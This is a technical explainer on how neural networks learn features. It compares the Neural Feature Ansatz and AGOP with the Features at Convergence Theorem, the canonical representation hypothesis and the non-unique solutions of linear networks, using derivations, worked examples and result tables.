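where K is the average of (grad_z f)(grad_z f)^T. The weights W therefore appear in both matrices, and the only difference is the K in the middle. K describes how sensitive the output is to each direction in z, the layer's values before the activation function. If K is a multiple of the identity, the NFA holds exactly with α = 1. In a balanced two-layer linear network, K = W2^T W2 = W1 W1^T, which gives α = 1/2.

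In both cases, K shares eigenvectors with the output-side Gram matrix W W^T. These eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of W, the directions in which the layer stretches its output. For any layer, if K has the same eigenvectors as W W^T, then AGOP has the same eigenvectors as W^T W. The researchers define a pre-activation tangent kernel (PTK), whose entries are the inner products of grad_z f for pairs of examples. Multiplying each entry by h · h', the inner product of the activations entering the layer, gives the layer's contribution to the NTK. K is built from the same gradients as the PTK, so the researchers describe the NFA as an alignment between the weights and the PTK.

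They tested this on a task in which the target is x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 + x4x5 + x5x1 and the other input coordinates are irrelevant. After training, the cosine between W^T W and the AGOP in the first layer was 0.93. K was far from a multiple of the identity, since the standard deviation of its eigenvalues was 5.9 times their average. When they replaced K with a matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the cosine fell to 0.53. So some similarity remains just because W appears in both matrices, but the close match in this network required K and W to align.

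The target also has a gradient outer product, which doesn't depend on any network. With normally distributed inputs, its entries are 2 on the diagonal for the five relevant coordinates, 1 for pairs of these coordinates that never appear in the same product, and 0 elsewhere. Both W^T W and AGOP resembled this matrix after training, so in this case W^T W revealed the structure of the task.

### Why gradient descent produces the alignment

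To isolate the effect of training, Beaglehole and colleagues write the weights as W = W0 + D, where W0 is the starting matrix and D is the change. They then compare D^T D with D^T K D, which they call the centred versions of W^T W and AGOP. The correlation between the centred matrices was consistently higher than that between W^T W and AGOP in fully connected networks on six image datasets, in a convolutional network and in a small GPT-style language model. In most of these experiments, the ordinary correlation approached the centred one late in training, as D came to make up most of W.

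A simplified example shows why D aligns with K. For one output, the first small gradient step is the learning rate times the sum of r_i g_i h_i^T over examples, where r_i is the remaining error, g_i is now grad_z f and h_i is the layer's input. If g_i is the same vector g for every example, then K = g g^T and D is proportional to g v^T, where v is the sum of r_i h_i. Both D^T D and D^T K D are proportional to v v^T, so their correlation is exactly 1. The two products match because g determines both how the weights change and how sensitive the output is.

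In real networks the g_i differ, but the match can still hold. After the first step, D^T D is a sum over pairs of examples that weights each pair by its entry in the PTK matrix. D^T K D is the same sum, up to a constant, but with the square of the PTK matrix. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two sums are often similar. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between the initial growth of the two matrices approaches 1 if the inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, the single hidden layer is very wide, the outputs start at zero and the target has a linear component.

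The proof covers only the very start of training. Predicting the correlation later would require tracking how K changes. Even at the start, gradient descent doesn't always produce the match, which depends partly on the data. The researchers constructed datasets that reduce it by choosing inputs and labels for which the PTK matrix and its square give different results. Their formula closely predicted the correlations measured in a network with squared activations and 1,024 inputs, hidden units and examples.

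The researchers also tried to strengthen the match directly with a training rule called Speed Limited Optimization. It rescales each layer's gradient to a fixed length, so the layer keeps moving at the same speed however small its gradient becomes. On the task with five products, they made the first layer move 250,000 times as fast as the other layers. Both correlations came close to 1 at every scale of the starting weights, and W^T W and AGOP became more similar to the target's own matrix. With ordinary training from large starting weights, W^T W stayed close to a multiple of the identity.

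This is better evidence than a correlation in a finished network, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. But the rule changes several things at once. The first layer moves far from its starting weights while the later layers hardly move, so K may change slowly and be easier to align with, as the researchers point out. The experiment shows that large weight changes can produce both a close match and useful features, but not that the match produces the features.

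### A nonlinear network that breaks the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues use the function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) to show that the NFA can fail even in a network that fits its target perfectly. A network with two hidden ReLU units and no constant terms can compute this function only if each unit responds to a single input, so its W^T W is diagonal, for instance the identity. The AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and all its positive powers also have nonzero off-diagonal entries, so none of them is proportional to W^T W.

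We can also see the failure in K. Since W is the identity, z equals x and K equals the AGOP. Its off-diagonal entries come from inputs that switch on both units, whose effects on the output then add up. W^T W contains no information about which units are on together. The cosine between the identity and this AGOP is still 0.89, so someone relying on a correlation might miss the failure.

If we add a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero, the function and its AGOP stay the same, but W^T W now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This is exactly proportional to the AGOP, so the NFA now holds with α = 1, even though the added unit has no effect on the output.

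The counterexample shows that such networks can exist, but training might rarely produce them when networks are wide. Tansley and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers on targets that depend on only 5 directions in a 20-dimensional input. The first layer's W^T W developed about five large eigenvalues, which stood out more clearly with more training data. The NFA may therefore help identify which directions matter even when it does not measure exactly how much they matter.

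### Learning features from AGOP without backpropagation

We can compute AGOP for any differentiable predictor, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to build a learning method that doesn't use a neural network. They started from kernel machines, which predict the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The kernel is a fixed formula for computing these similarities, so an ordinary kernel machine can't learn which parts of the input matter.

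A recursive feature machine (RFM) adds a matrix M to the kernel, which now measures the distance between x and x' as the square root of (x − x')^T M (x − x'). The method begins with M equal to the identity and repeats three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Compute the AGOP of the resulting predictor.
3. Use this AGOP as the new M.

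Each round stretches distances along directions that affect the predictions and shrinks them along directions that don't. The rounds don't use backpropagation, which computes a network's weight gradients layer by layer. On 12 CelebA tasks, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of W^T W in the first layer of a trained network.

RFMs also predict well. Their average accuracy on the 121 tabular tasks was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. They took 40 minutes to train, compared with 5 hours for the networks. AGOP is therefore useful for learning features. But M could resemble W^T W even if networks don't use AGOP, because RFMs and networks both have to find the same predictive directions in the same data.

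AGOP may also help explain why the activations of each class merge in neural collapse, and Beaglehole and colleagues cite earlier work that connects AGOP to neural collapse. Multiplying activations by a power of AGOP shrinks the differences between them that hardly affect the output, which would include many of the differences within a class.

### Grokking as a test of AGOP features

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a model has fitted its training data perfectly. The standard example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network trains on some of the possible sums modulo a prime number and has to predict the others. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used RFMs to test whether AGOP features are enough to produce grokking.

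They represented each number from 0 to 60 as a one-hot vector, so a pair of numbers has 122 input coordinates. In each round, M was the square root of the AGOP. The kernel machine fitted the training data exactly in every round, so the training loss was always zero. For about eight rounds, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and the test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. The same happened for subtraction, multiplication and division.

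Only M changed from round to round, so the improvement must have come from the features. While the test loss was still flat, M was already developing a striped pattern. The block that links the first number to the second became circulant, with each row equal to the previous row shifted by one place. With three numbers instead of 61, such a block might have the rows (5, 1, 2), (2, 5, 1) and (1, 2, 5). The pattern fits the task because modular arithmetic works the same way at every position on the clock. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared after the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

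The researchers tracked progress by measuring how far M was from being circulant and how similar it was to the AGOP of a fully trained model. Both measures changed gradually before the jump. We need the fully trained model to calculate the similarity, so we can't use it to predict the jump. We can calculate how far M is from being circulant from M alone, but only if we already know to look for that pattern.

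These experiments show that repeated use of AGOP is enough to produce grokking in a kernel machine, without a neural network or gradient descent. The evidence about neural networks is less direct. Networks trained on the same tasks also developed circulant patterns in their Gram matrices, which correlated strongly with AGOP. When Mallinar and colleagues multiplied the inputs by random block-circulant matrices before training, networks learned the tasks much faster, and kernel machines could solve them without feature learning. The circulant pattern therefore helps even if AGOP isn't its source.

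### Cause and content

Gradient descent never computes AGOP, so the correlations don't justify calling it a "mechanism", as Mikhail Belkin does in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn*. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) call the NFA "an educated guess" in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* and propose replacing it with a theorem about fully trained networks.

One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' own theorems shows how the match can arise without the AGOP influencing the weights. The theorem covers a ReLU network whose first layer has arbitrary fixed weights and whose later layers are random and extremely wide. For normally distributed inputs, the AGOP, averaged over the random output weights, is proportional to W1^T W1. The first layer could be random or copied from a network trained on another task. The later layers have learned nothing, so the AGOP gets its structure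 from the first layer's weights.

Even if W^T W matched the AGOP perfectly, it wouldn't fully describe what a network has learned, because the AGOP leaves out a lot. The functions x, −x and |x| all have the same AGOP, since squaring the gradient removes its sign. Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to a function ruins its predictions without changing its AGOP. Conversely, two functions can make almost the same predictions and have very different AGOPs. For example, x2 and x2 + 0.1 cos(100 x1) never differ by more than 0.1, but if x1 is uniform between −π and π, the cosine similarity between their AGOPs is only 0.02, because the ripple is so steep.

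AGOP can still show which parts of an input a network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs with 90.8% test accuracy. The diagonals of both W^T W and AGOP were largest around the eyes, not the lips. They then replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, and accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they did the same with the eyes, using AGOP to choose the pixels, accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance.

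This test measured how changing the inputs affected the predictions, so it supports the conclusion that the network relied on the eyes. When we have the data and the network, we can compute AGOP directly and don't need W^T W as a substitute.

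## What weight decay forces the Gram matrices to be at convergence

Weight decay removes an imbalance between layers. At convergence, it also makes each layer's Gram matrices equal to an expression in the activations and loss gradients at that layer. *FACT*, the later version of the paper by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, offers this equality as an alternative to the NFA. The equality holds for any differentiable loss and almost any architecture, but networks that have learned very different things can all satisfy it.

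### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Weight decay of strength κ adds κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. At a stationary point, where the gradient of this total is zero, every layer satisfies

average of grad_W L = −κW,

where the average runs over the training examples. Multiplying by W^T on the left and using the input-side identity for single gradient steps, W^T (grad_W L) = (grad_h L) h^T, gives

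W^T W = −(1/κ) × average of (grad_h L) h^T

Multiplying by W^T on the right instead gives the output-side version:

W W^T = −(1/κ) × average of (grad_z L) z^T

Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the first equation the Features at Convergence Theorem, and they also call its right-hand side FACT. The proof requires only that the network multiplies activations by W. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues had already derived both equations in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024), as a lemma for a different argument.

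We can check the theorem on a model with one weight, which predicts wx. Let the only training example be x = y = 1, the loss be half the squared error, and κ = 0.1. The gradient of the loss plus the weight decay penalty is w − 1 + 0.1w, which is zero at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.909, so w² is about 0.826. At this point grad_z L = w − 1 = −0.0909 and grad_h L = w(w − 1) = −0.0826. Dividing grad_h L by −κ gives 0.826, which matches w². The output-side version gives the same number.

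FACT computes w² from the small error that weight decay leaves. With κ = 0.01 the error shrinks to about 0.0099, but the formula also divides by the smaller κ, so it still gives the correct w², now 0.980. Without weight decay the model fits the example perfectly, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### Before convergence

Under gradient flow with weight decay, the Gram matrix changes at the rate

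d(W^T W)/dt = κ (FACT + FACT^T − 2 W^T W)

The average of FACT and its transpose therefore differs from W^T W by the Gram matrix's current rate of change divided by 2κ. If κ is 0.0001, even a slow change makes a large difference, because dividing by 2κ multiplies it by 5,000. In the one-weight model with κ = 0.1, FACT is 2.5 at w = 0.5, ten times the w² of 0.25.

This explains a limitation that Boix-Adsera and colleagues report. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between FACT and W^T W was low for most of training, then rose sharply to near-perfect at the end.

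The same equation shows how weight decay limits the influence of early training. Its solution is a running average of the symmetric part of FACT. Old contributions to this average fade as e^(−2κt), as does the initial W^T W. Under gradient flow without weight decay, all changes to W^T W since the start add up without fading.

### FACT, the NFA and the equivariant NFA

Ziyin and colleagues propose a variant of the NFA that uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output:

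W^T W ∝ average of (grad_h L)(grad_h L)^T

They call it the equivariant NFA (eNFA), because it doesn't depend on how we express the network's outputs. Suppose a network predicts a person's height and weight, and we convert the predicted height from metres to centimetres and adjust the loss to match. The training problem and the weights W stay the same, but the height's contribution to AGOP becomes 10,000 times as large, so the NFA can't hold in both units except in special cases. The eNFA avoids this problem because it uses the loss gradients, which don't change. With a single output, changing the units only rescales AGOP, which doesn't affect the NFA.

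Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the three relations in fully connected ReLU networks, with 1,024 units per hidden layer for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The captions give five hidden layers, but the appendix also lists a depth of 3. They used squared loss and weight decay, and counted a network as converged once its loss on training batches was at most 0.001. The table shows correlations with the first layer's W^T W. The symmetrised version of FACT, the square root of FACT FACT^T, also equals W^T W at exact convergence.

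| Training data | Weight decay | FACT | Symmetrised FACT | AGOP^(1/2) | Square root of eNFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 | 0.797 |
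| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 | 0.714 |

FACT beats the NFA in every row except the first, but the comparison is uneven in the same way as the one between AGOP and the summed virtual covariance shifts. The theorem guarantees that FACT's correlation is 1 at a stationary point, so a lower value shows only that the network hadn't reached such a point. A network with a small training loss may still not be at a stationary point, because weight decay can keep changing the weights after the network fits its data.

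The number of training steps may explain the first row. With 200 epochs and batches of 64, a network takes about 3,200 steps on 1,000 images but about 188,000 on 60,000 images. If every run lasted the full 200 epochs, weight decay acted for far fewer steps on the smallest dataset.

The correlations for AGOP are in some ways more informative, because no theorem forces them to be high. They also show that switching to loss gradients made almost no difference in these networks.

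FACT has a practical advantage over the NFA because it needs no exponent. In linear networks with two to seven layers, the right exponent for the NFA depends on the depth, but FACT had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with W^T W at every depth tested.

### A converged network in which the NFA fails

To separate the two relations, Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a task with the target

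y = τ x1x2 + x3x4,

where τ is small. Almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, the input is instead random, with each coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2. The network has one hidden layer of at least seven units, which square their inputs.

At the common input, the target's gradient is (τ, τ, 0, 0). The product x3x4 contributes nothing there because both of its factors are zero, so AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. But weight decay favours the smallest weights that can compute the function, and the large term x3x4 needs larger weights than τ x1x2, even if it rarely matters in the data.

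For example, if τ = 0.02, the smallest weights that compute the target exactly give a diagonal W^T W with entries of about 0.058, 0.058, 0.79 and 0.79. If p = 0.00001, AGOP has entries of about 0.0004 in the block for the first two coordinates and less than 0.00002 in the block for the other two. Their cosine similarity is about 0.08. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on this task and found that W^T W had a similarity of 0.994 with FACT and below 0.068 with AGOP. They also prove that, for any positive power of AGOP, suitable choices of τ, p and the weight decay bring its similarity with W^T W as close to zero as we like.

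AGOP may not be the worse description of this network. It correctly shows that x1 and x2 matter more on typical inputs, while W^T W shows which term of the function is larger. If we compute AGOP over the random inputs alone, its similarity to W^T W rises to about 0.86. The failure therefore comes mostly from an extreme data distribution and could be rare in practice.

### Why the NFA often holds anyway

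Boix-Adsera and colleagues looked for an explanation in kernel machines by replacing AGOP with FACT in the recursive feature machine (RFM), which alternates between fitting a kernel machine and updating the matrix M in its kernel. FACT isn't symmetric before convergence, so they symmetrise it to get the new M. A second variant takes a geometric average with the previous M to make the updates more stable.

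| Method | Average test accuracy on 120 tabular datasets |
|---|---|
| RFM with FACT | 85.22% |
| RFM with FACT and averaging | 84.99% |
| RFM with AGOP | 85.10% |
| Same kernel without feature learning | 83.71% |

With either update, M also picked out the relevant coordinates in sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on the sign of the product of two to four of 50 input coordinates. With four relevant coordinates and a smaller training set, the FACT version improved suddenly, as neural networks do on this task. On addition modulo 61, both versions showed grokking and reached 100% test accuracy with block-circulant matrices. But without averaging, the FACT version often failed to converge on modular arithmetic, and on sparse parity it can become unstable if the updates continue after convergence.

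The two updates behave so similarly because they have nearly the same formula. Take a kernel of the form k(x^T M x'), and let α_i be the coefficient of training example i in the fitted predictor. Let P be the matrix with entries k'(x_i^T M x_j), where k' is the derivative of k. For n training examples,

FACT M = sum over i, j of P_ij (α_i · α_j) (M x_i)(M x_j)^T

AGOP = (1/n) × sum over i, j of (P²)_ij (α_i · α_j) (M x_i)(M x_j)^T

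The only difference, apart from the factor 1/n, is that AGOP has P² where FACT M has P. Beaglehole and colleagues' account of early training in neural networks also relies on the similarity between two sums that differ only in that one contains a matrix and the other contains its square.

If P² is roughly proportional to P, then AGOP is roughly proportional to the product FACT · M. At convergence FACT equals M, so AGOP is roughly proportional to M² and M to AGOP^(1/2), which is the NFA with exponent 1/2. The proportionality is exact if all the nonzero eigenvalues of P are equal, which we can't expect in general. For addition modulo 61, a linear fit of the entries of P² against those of P had an R² of 0.987.

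This is a plausible explanation of why the NFA often works, but the evidence comes from kernel machines, and the key proportionality was tested on only one task. In neural networks the later layers also learn, and the formula for P doesn't apply directly.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin and colleagues use the same stationarity equations to make a broader claim, which also covers the activations. They compare three matrices on each side of a layer:

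| | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | average of h h^T | average of z z^T |
| Loss gradients | average of (grad_h L)(grad_h L)^T | average of (grad_z L)(grad_z L)^T |
| Weights | W^T W | W W^T |

The canonical representation hypothesis (CRH) is that, after training, the three matrices in each column are proportional to one another. Each of the two columns contains three pairs of matrices, so there are six alignments. The eNFA is the alignment between gradients and weights on the input side.

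If the CRH held exactly, we could compute the average outer product of a layer's activations from its weights, up to scale. But the weights would contain less information about the task. Since z = W h, the average of z z^T is W (average of h h^T) W^T. If the average of h h^T is proportional to W^T W, then the average of z z^T is proportional to (W W^T)². The CRH also requires the average of z z^T to be proportional to W W^T. Both can be true only if all the nonzero eigenvalues of W W^T are equal, so the Gram matrix would show which directions the layer uses but not how strongly it uses each one.

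The two-mode linear network with whitened inputs can't satisfy the CRH at its first layer, because the average of h h^T is the identity while W1^T W1 has unequal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues differ because the modes have unequal strengths. The CRH describes the last layers of classifiers better. Ziyin and colleagues prove that it holds at a classifier's last layer exactly when neural collapse occurs, provided that the classifier fits its data perfectly and its output errors are equally large and uncorrelated across classes.

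### Gradient noise and weight decay

According to Ziyin and colleagues, the alignments come from a balance between gradient noise and weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example or a small batch at each step, so the weights keep moving even when the average step is zero. This noise tends to enlarge the weights and activations, while weight decay shrinks them.

For the output-side Gram matrix, the argument begins with a step on a single example, which changes W by

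ΔW = −η [(grad_z L) h^T + κW]

The resulting change in W W^T is ΔW W^T + W ΔW^T + ΔW ΔW^T. If the average of ΔW is zero and W W^T doesn't change on average either, the average of ΔW ΔW^T must also be zero. Suppose that |h|² is about the same for all examples. Expanding the product and substituting the output-side version of FACT then gives

|h|² × average of (grad_z L)(grad_z L)^T = κ² W W^T

This is the alignment between gradients and weights on the output side. By the same calculation, W^T W is proportional to the average of h h^T. The remaining alignments follow from similar conditions on the activations and gradients.

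Taken literally, these assumptions are too strong. The matrix ΔW ΔW^T has no negative eigenvalues, so its average is zero only if ΔW is zero for every example. Then (grad_z L) h^T equals −κW for every example, so W has rank one. With batches of B examples, W has rank at most B. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions require steps with no variance, which training usually doesn't reach, and they consider this a main reason the alignments break.

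The part of the proof about activations has another gap. It tracks how a step on one example changes that example's activations, but ignores how steps on other examples change them. In a converged network the two effects can cancel without either being zero. The proof is therefore best understood as motivation for the hypothesis, which has to rest on experiments.

### Power laws when alignments break

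Ziyin and colleagues don't expect all six alignments to hold in every layer. They prove that if at least one holds on each side, the three matrices on each side are still related by powers, at least within a subspace.

For example, suppose that activations align with gradients on the input side, and gradients align with weights on the output side. The chain rule gives grad_h L = W^T (grad_z L), so

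average of (grad_h L)(grad_h L)^T ∝ W^T (W W^T) W = (W^T W)²

The average of h h^T is then also proportional to (W^T W)², and multiplying by W and W^T gives

average of z z^T ∝ W (W^T W)² W^T = (W W^T)³

On the output side, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix are therefore proportional to the cubes of the gradient matrix's eigenvalues. If activations align with weights on the input side instead, the same steps give an exponent of 2. The paper lists nine such combinations, which it calls phases, with exponents between −1 and 3.

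In a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, trained on web text, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix scaled roughly as the cube of the gradient matrix's eigenvalues in the first layer, as their square in the second, and in direct proportion to them in the later layers. These whole-number exponents are weak evidence for any particular phase, because direct proportionality is expected in several phases. A stricter test would be to predict a layer's phase before measuring its exponents.

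### Evidence for the alignments

To measure alignment, Ziyin and colleagues scaled each activation and gradient vector to length 1, subtracted the mean and computed the correlation between the resulting matrices. They chose this procedure because it gave the strongest alignment in pilot experiments, so the reported alignment is somewhat stronger than it is for the raw matrices in the theory.

In the last two layers of a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the alignment was above 0.7 early in training and kept increasing. In the transformer, the researchers tested only the alignment between activations and gradients. It was stronger than the alignment between different attention heads of the same layer, and well above the value of about 0.14 for random matrices of similar rank. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, the same alignment was good in the fully connected layers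 but weaker in the convolutional ones.

Experiments with fully connected networks on synthetic data support the role of weight decay more directly. Stronger weight decay consistently improved the alignment, and all six relations held well when it was strong. When weight decay was weak, two relations remained strong, as the theory predicts: activations with weights on the output side, and gradients with weights on the input side. Alignment was usually better in deeper layers and in layers whose activations occupied fewer dimensions.

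So W W^T may be a reasonable guide to a layer's output activations even with weak weight decay, but W^T W is a less reliable guide to its input activations.

### Adaptive optimisers and the choice of solution

Momentum doesn't affect FACT at a stationary point, because it only combines gradients that are all zero on average. The same is true of Adam if weight decay is part of the loss. One example is the network with ten hidden units that Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained with Adam on the constructed task.

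AdamW, a common optimiser for large language models, differs because it applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradients. When its average step is zero, κW balances the rescaled gradient, for which the input-side identity doesn't hold. Boix-Adsera and colleagues note that developers often train language models with fairly strong weight decay, but strong decay alone doesn't make FACT apply to those models.

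Even an exact match doesn't tell us which solution training has reached. Both sides of FACT contain W, since grad_h L = W^T (grad_z L), so we can't use it to calculate W^T W from the data alone. In the two-layer linear network, a mode with strength s in the network and s* in the task has eigenvalue s in W1^T W1 at any stationary point, and eigenvalue s(s* − s)/κ in FACT. These are equal if s = s* − κ, but also if s = 0. For the task with strengths 3 and 1 and κ = 0.1, four different Gram matrices therefore satisfy the theorem:

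| Modes learned | Eigenvalues of W1^T W1 |
|---|---|
| Both | 2.9, 0.9 |
| Strong mode only | 2.9, 0 |
| Weak mode only | 0, 0.9 |
| Neither | 0, 0 |

Only the first minimises the loss, but a network that starts with small weights can spend a long time near the second, where FACT may already closely match W1^T W1. If the strong mode has settled at 2.9 and the weak one has reached only 0.01, FACT has eigenvalues 2.9 and 0.099. Its cosine similarity to W1^T W1 is 0.9995, although the network has learned only 1% of the weak mode.

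Solutions that predict equally well can also have different Gram matrices. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the FACT and AGOP versions of the RFM learned different matrices from the same modular addition examples, though both reached perfect test accuracy.

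## Networks with the same function and different Gram matrices

The two versions of the recursive feature machine that reached perfect accuracy with different matrices were trained by different rules. In a linear network, we can change the Gram matrices without training and keep every prediction the same.

### One function, any Gram matrix

Take a two-layer linear network, and let Q be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. (This Q is unrelated to the stacked weights in QQ^T.) Replace W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q^(−1). The function stays the same, because the two new factors cancel:

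(W2 Q^(−1)) (Q W1) = W2 W1

But the Gram matrices at the two ends of the network become

W1^T W1 → W1^T (Q^T Q) W1

W2 W2^T → W2 (Q^T Q)^(−1) W2^T

If Q is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), both matrices stay the same. Any other Q changes both, as long as each layer uses every hidden direction. If a layer leaves some direction unused, Q can stretch that direction without affecting the layer's Gram matrix.

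The two-item task, where Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), shows how large the effect can be. Start with W1 = I and W2 = Σ, which solve the task, and apply different matrices Q:

| Q | W1^T W1: diagonal, off-diagonal | Cosine between the items | W2 W2^T: diagonal, off-diagonal | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, or any rotation | 1, 0 | 0 | 5, 4 | 12 |
| Rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 5, 4 | 0.8 | 1, 0 | 12 |
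| Rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 5, −4 | −0.8 | 4.56, 4.44 | 19.1 |
| Square root of Σ | 2, 1 | 0.5 | 2, 1 | 8 |

All these networks make identical predictions, but the hidden activations for the two items are perpendicular in one, similar in another and nearly opposite in a third.

The network input Gram W1^T W1 can be any symmetric matrix G with only positive eigenvalues, because the weights W1 = G^(1/2) and W2 = Σ G^(−1/2) solve the task and give W1^T W1 = G. Changing W2 changes the function but leaves W1^T W1 the same. So if we don't know how the weights were obtained, we can't infer anything about this network's function from W1^T W1 alone.

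Gradient flow from a given start reaches only one of these solutions, which depends on the imbalance that the network inherits from its initialization.

### Four classes of solutions

Braun and colleagues worked out all the weights that minimise the squared loss of a two-layer linear network. Their result holds for any dataset and training method, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

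The matrices Q generate all of these solutions only if the network has as many outputs as inputs and the task uses every direction. Otherwise there is more freedom, and how much depends on which input directions are relevant, irrelevant or unobserved. A relevant direction affects the best linear prediction of the targets. An irrelevant direction varies in the data but doesn't affect that prediction, and an unobserved direction never occurs in the data.

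Let U S V^T be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares solution, the smallest matrix that gives the best linear predictions. Let P_i and P_u be the projections onto the irrelevant and unobserved directions. Every optimal first layer then has the form

W1 = Q √S V^T + Γ1 P_i + Γ2 P_u

Here Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, and Γ2 is arbitrary. Γ1 is nearly so, but the second layer must be able to cancel whatever the irrelevant inputs add to the predictions. (The paper expresses this condition as a comparison of two ranks, which is necessary but not sufficient. If one irrelevant direction produces the same hidden activations as a relevant one, the second layer can't cancel it, even if another irrelevant direction makes the ranks match.)

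Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of optimal solutions. In the table, A stands for Q √S V^T + Γ1 P_i, and Ŷ holds the network's predictions for the training examples.

| Class | What the solution minimises, besides the loss | RSM | Do the data fix the RSM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | X^T A^T A X | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the function, \|W2 W1\|² | X^T A^T A X | No |
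| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and output weights, \|W1 X\|² + \|W2\|² | (Ŷ^T Ŷ)^(1/2) | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | All weights, \|W1\|² + \|W2\|² | X^T V S V^T X | Yes |

In the paper, the third RSM is O N O^T, where N holds the singular values of Ŷ and the columns of O are the corresponding singular vectors over the examples. This is the square root of the matrix of inner products between the network's predictions, so it depends on the inputs only through those predictions. The RSM of a minimum weight-norm solution combines the similarities of the inputs with those of the targets. If the inputs are whitened, the two minimum-norm classes are identical.

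A small task with three inputs and one output shows the differences. The training data are example A, with input (2, 0, 0) and target 2, and example B, with input (0, 1, 0) and target 0. The first input is relevant, the second is irrelevant and the third is unobserved. Let a, b and c be the columns of W1, and w the single row of W2.

| Class | Conditions on the weights | RSM entry A–A | A–B | B–B |
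|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | w·a = 1, w·b = 0 | 4\|a\|² | 2 a·b | \|b\|² |
| Least-squares | Also w·c = 0 | 4\|a\|² | 2 a·b | \|b\|² |
| Minimum representation norm | w = 2a, \|a\|² = 0.5, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum weight norm | w = a, \|a\|² = 1, b = c = 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the general class, two examples with different targets can have nearly parallel hidden activations. For instance, the activations a = (1, 0) and b = (10, 1) have a cosine of 0.995, but with w = (1, −10) the network predicts both targets exactly.

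The example also shows that a unique RSM doesn't guarantee a unique Gram matrix. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the weights c on the unobserved input can take any value. They affect W1^T W1 but not the RSM, because no training example uses them. Only the minimum weight-norm class determines the whole matrix, W1^T W1 = V S V^T. Zero-balanced networks reach the same result when their inputs are whitened.

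### Task-agnostic and task-specific representations

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its RSM, and task-agnostic if the RSM also depends on which optimal weights the network has. The minimum-norm classes are task-specific and the other two are task-agnostic.

The researchers illustrate the difference with 16 items in a hierarchy of living things and objects. Each item's input is a random vector, and its targets give its position in the hierarchy. They found a least-squares solution whose hidden activations show an elephant when plotted as an image. The RSM of these activations has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

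In the minimum representation-norm solution, the activations look random, but the RSM clearly shows the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the random input codes partly obscure the hierarchy. In a short conference version of their paper, Braun and colleagues describe it as only weakly preserved. "Task-specific" therefore means that the data determine the similarities, but the similarities can still be hard to interpret.

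Even a task-specific RSM doesn't determine the function. The formula X^T V S V^T X leaves out U, the output directions, so rotating or relabeling the outputs of a minimum weight-norm network changes the function but not the RSM or W1^T W1.

### Random walks among solutions

Researchers often compare networks, or a network and a brain, through their activations. To see how these comparisons depend on which solution a network has reached, Braun and colleagues moved networks between solutions of small random tasks. The networks had six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, and each task had four training examples. In the task-agnostic case, each step added random noise to the weights and then used gradient descent to return to an optimal solution. In the minimum-norm cases, the steps mainly rotated the hidden layer.

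Linear predictivity, a common way to compare networks, measures how well a linear regression on one network's activations predicts another's. In these experiments it depended more on the class of solution than on the function the networks computed. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks' activations best, even when those networks computed a different function. Predictions were worst from a task-specific network to a task-agnostic one, even when both computed the same function.

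The result depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. A least-squares solution typically has four linearly independent activation vectors for the four examples, and a linear map can turn these into any other four vectors. A minimum-norm solution of a task with two outputs has activations in only two dimensions. The experiment exaggerates the problem because the researchers measured the fit on the same four examples they used for the regression. With many more examples than dimensions, a good fit would be harder to get by accident, but a low-dimensional representation would still predict a high-dimensional one poorly.

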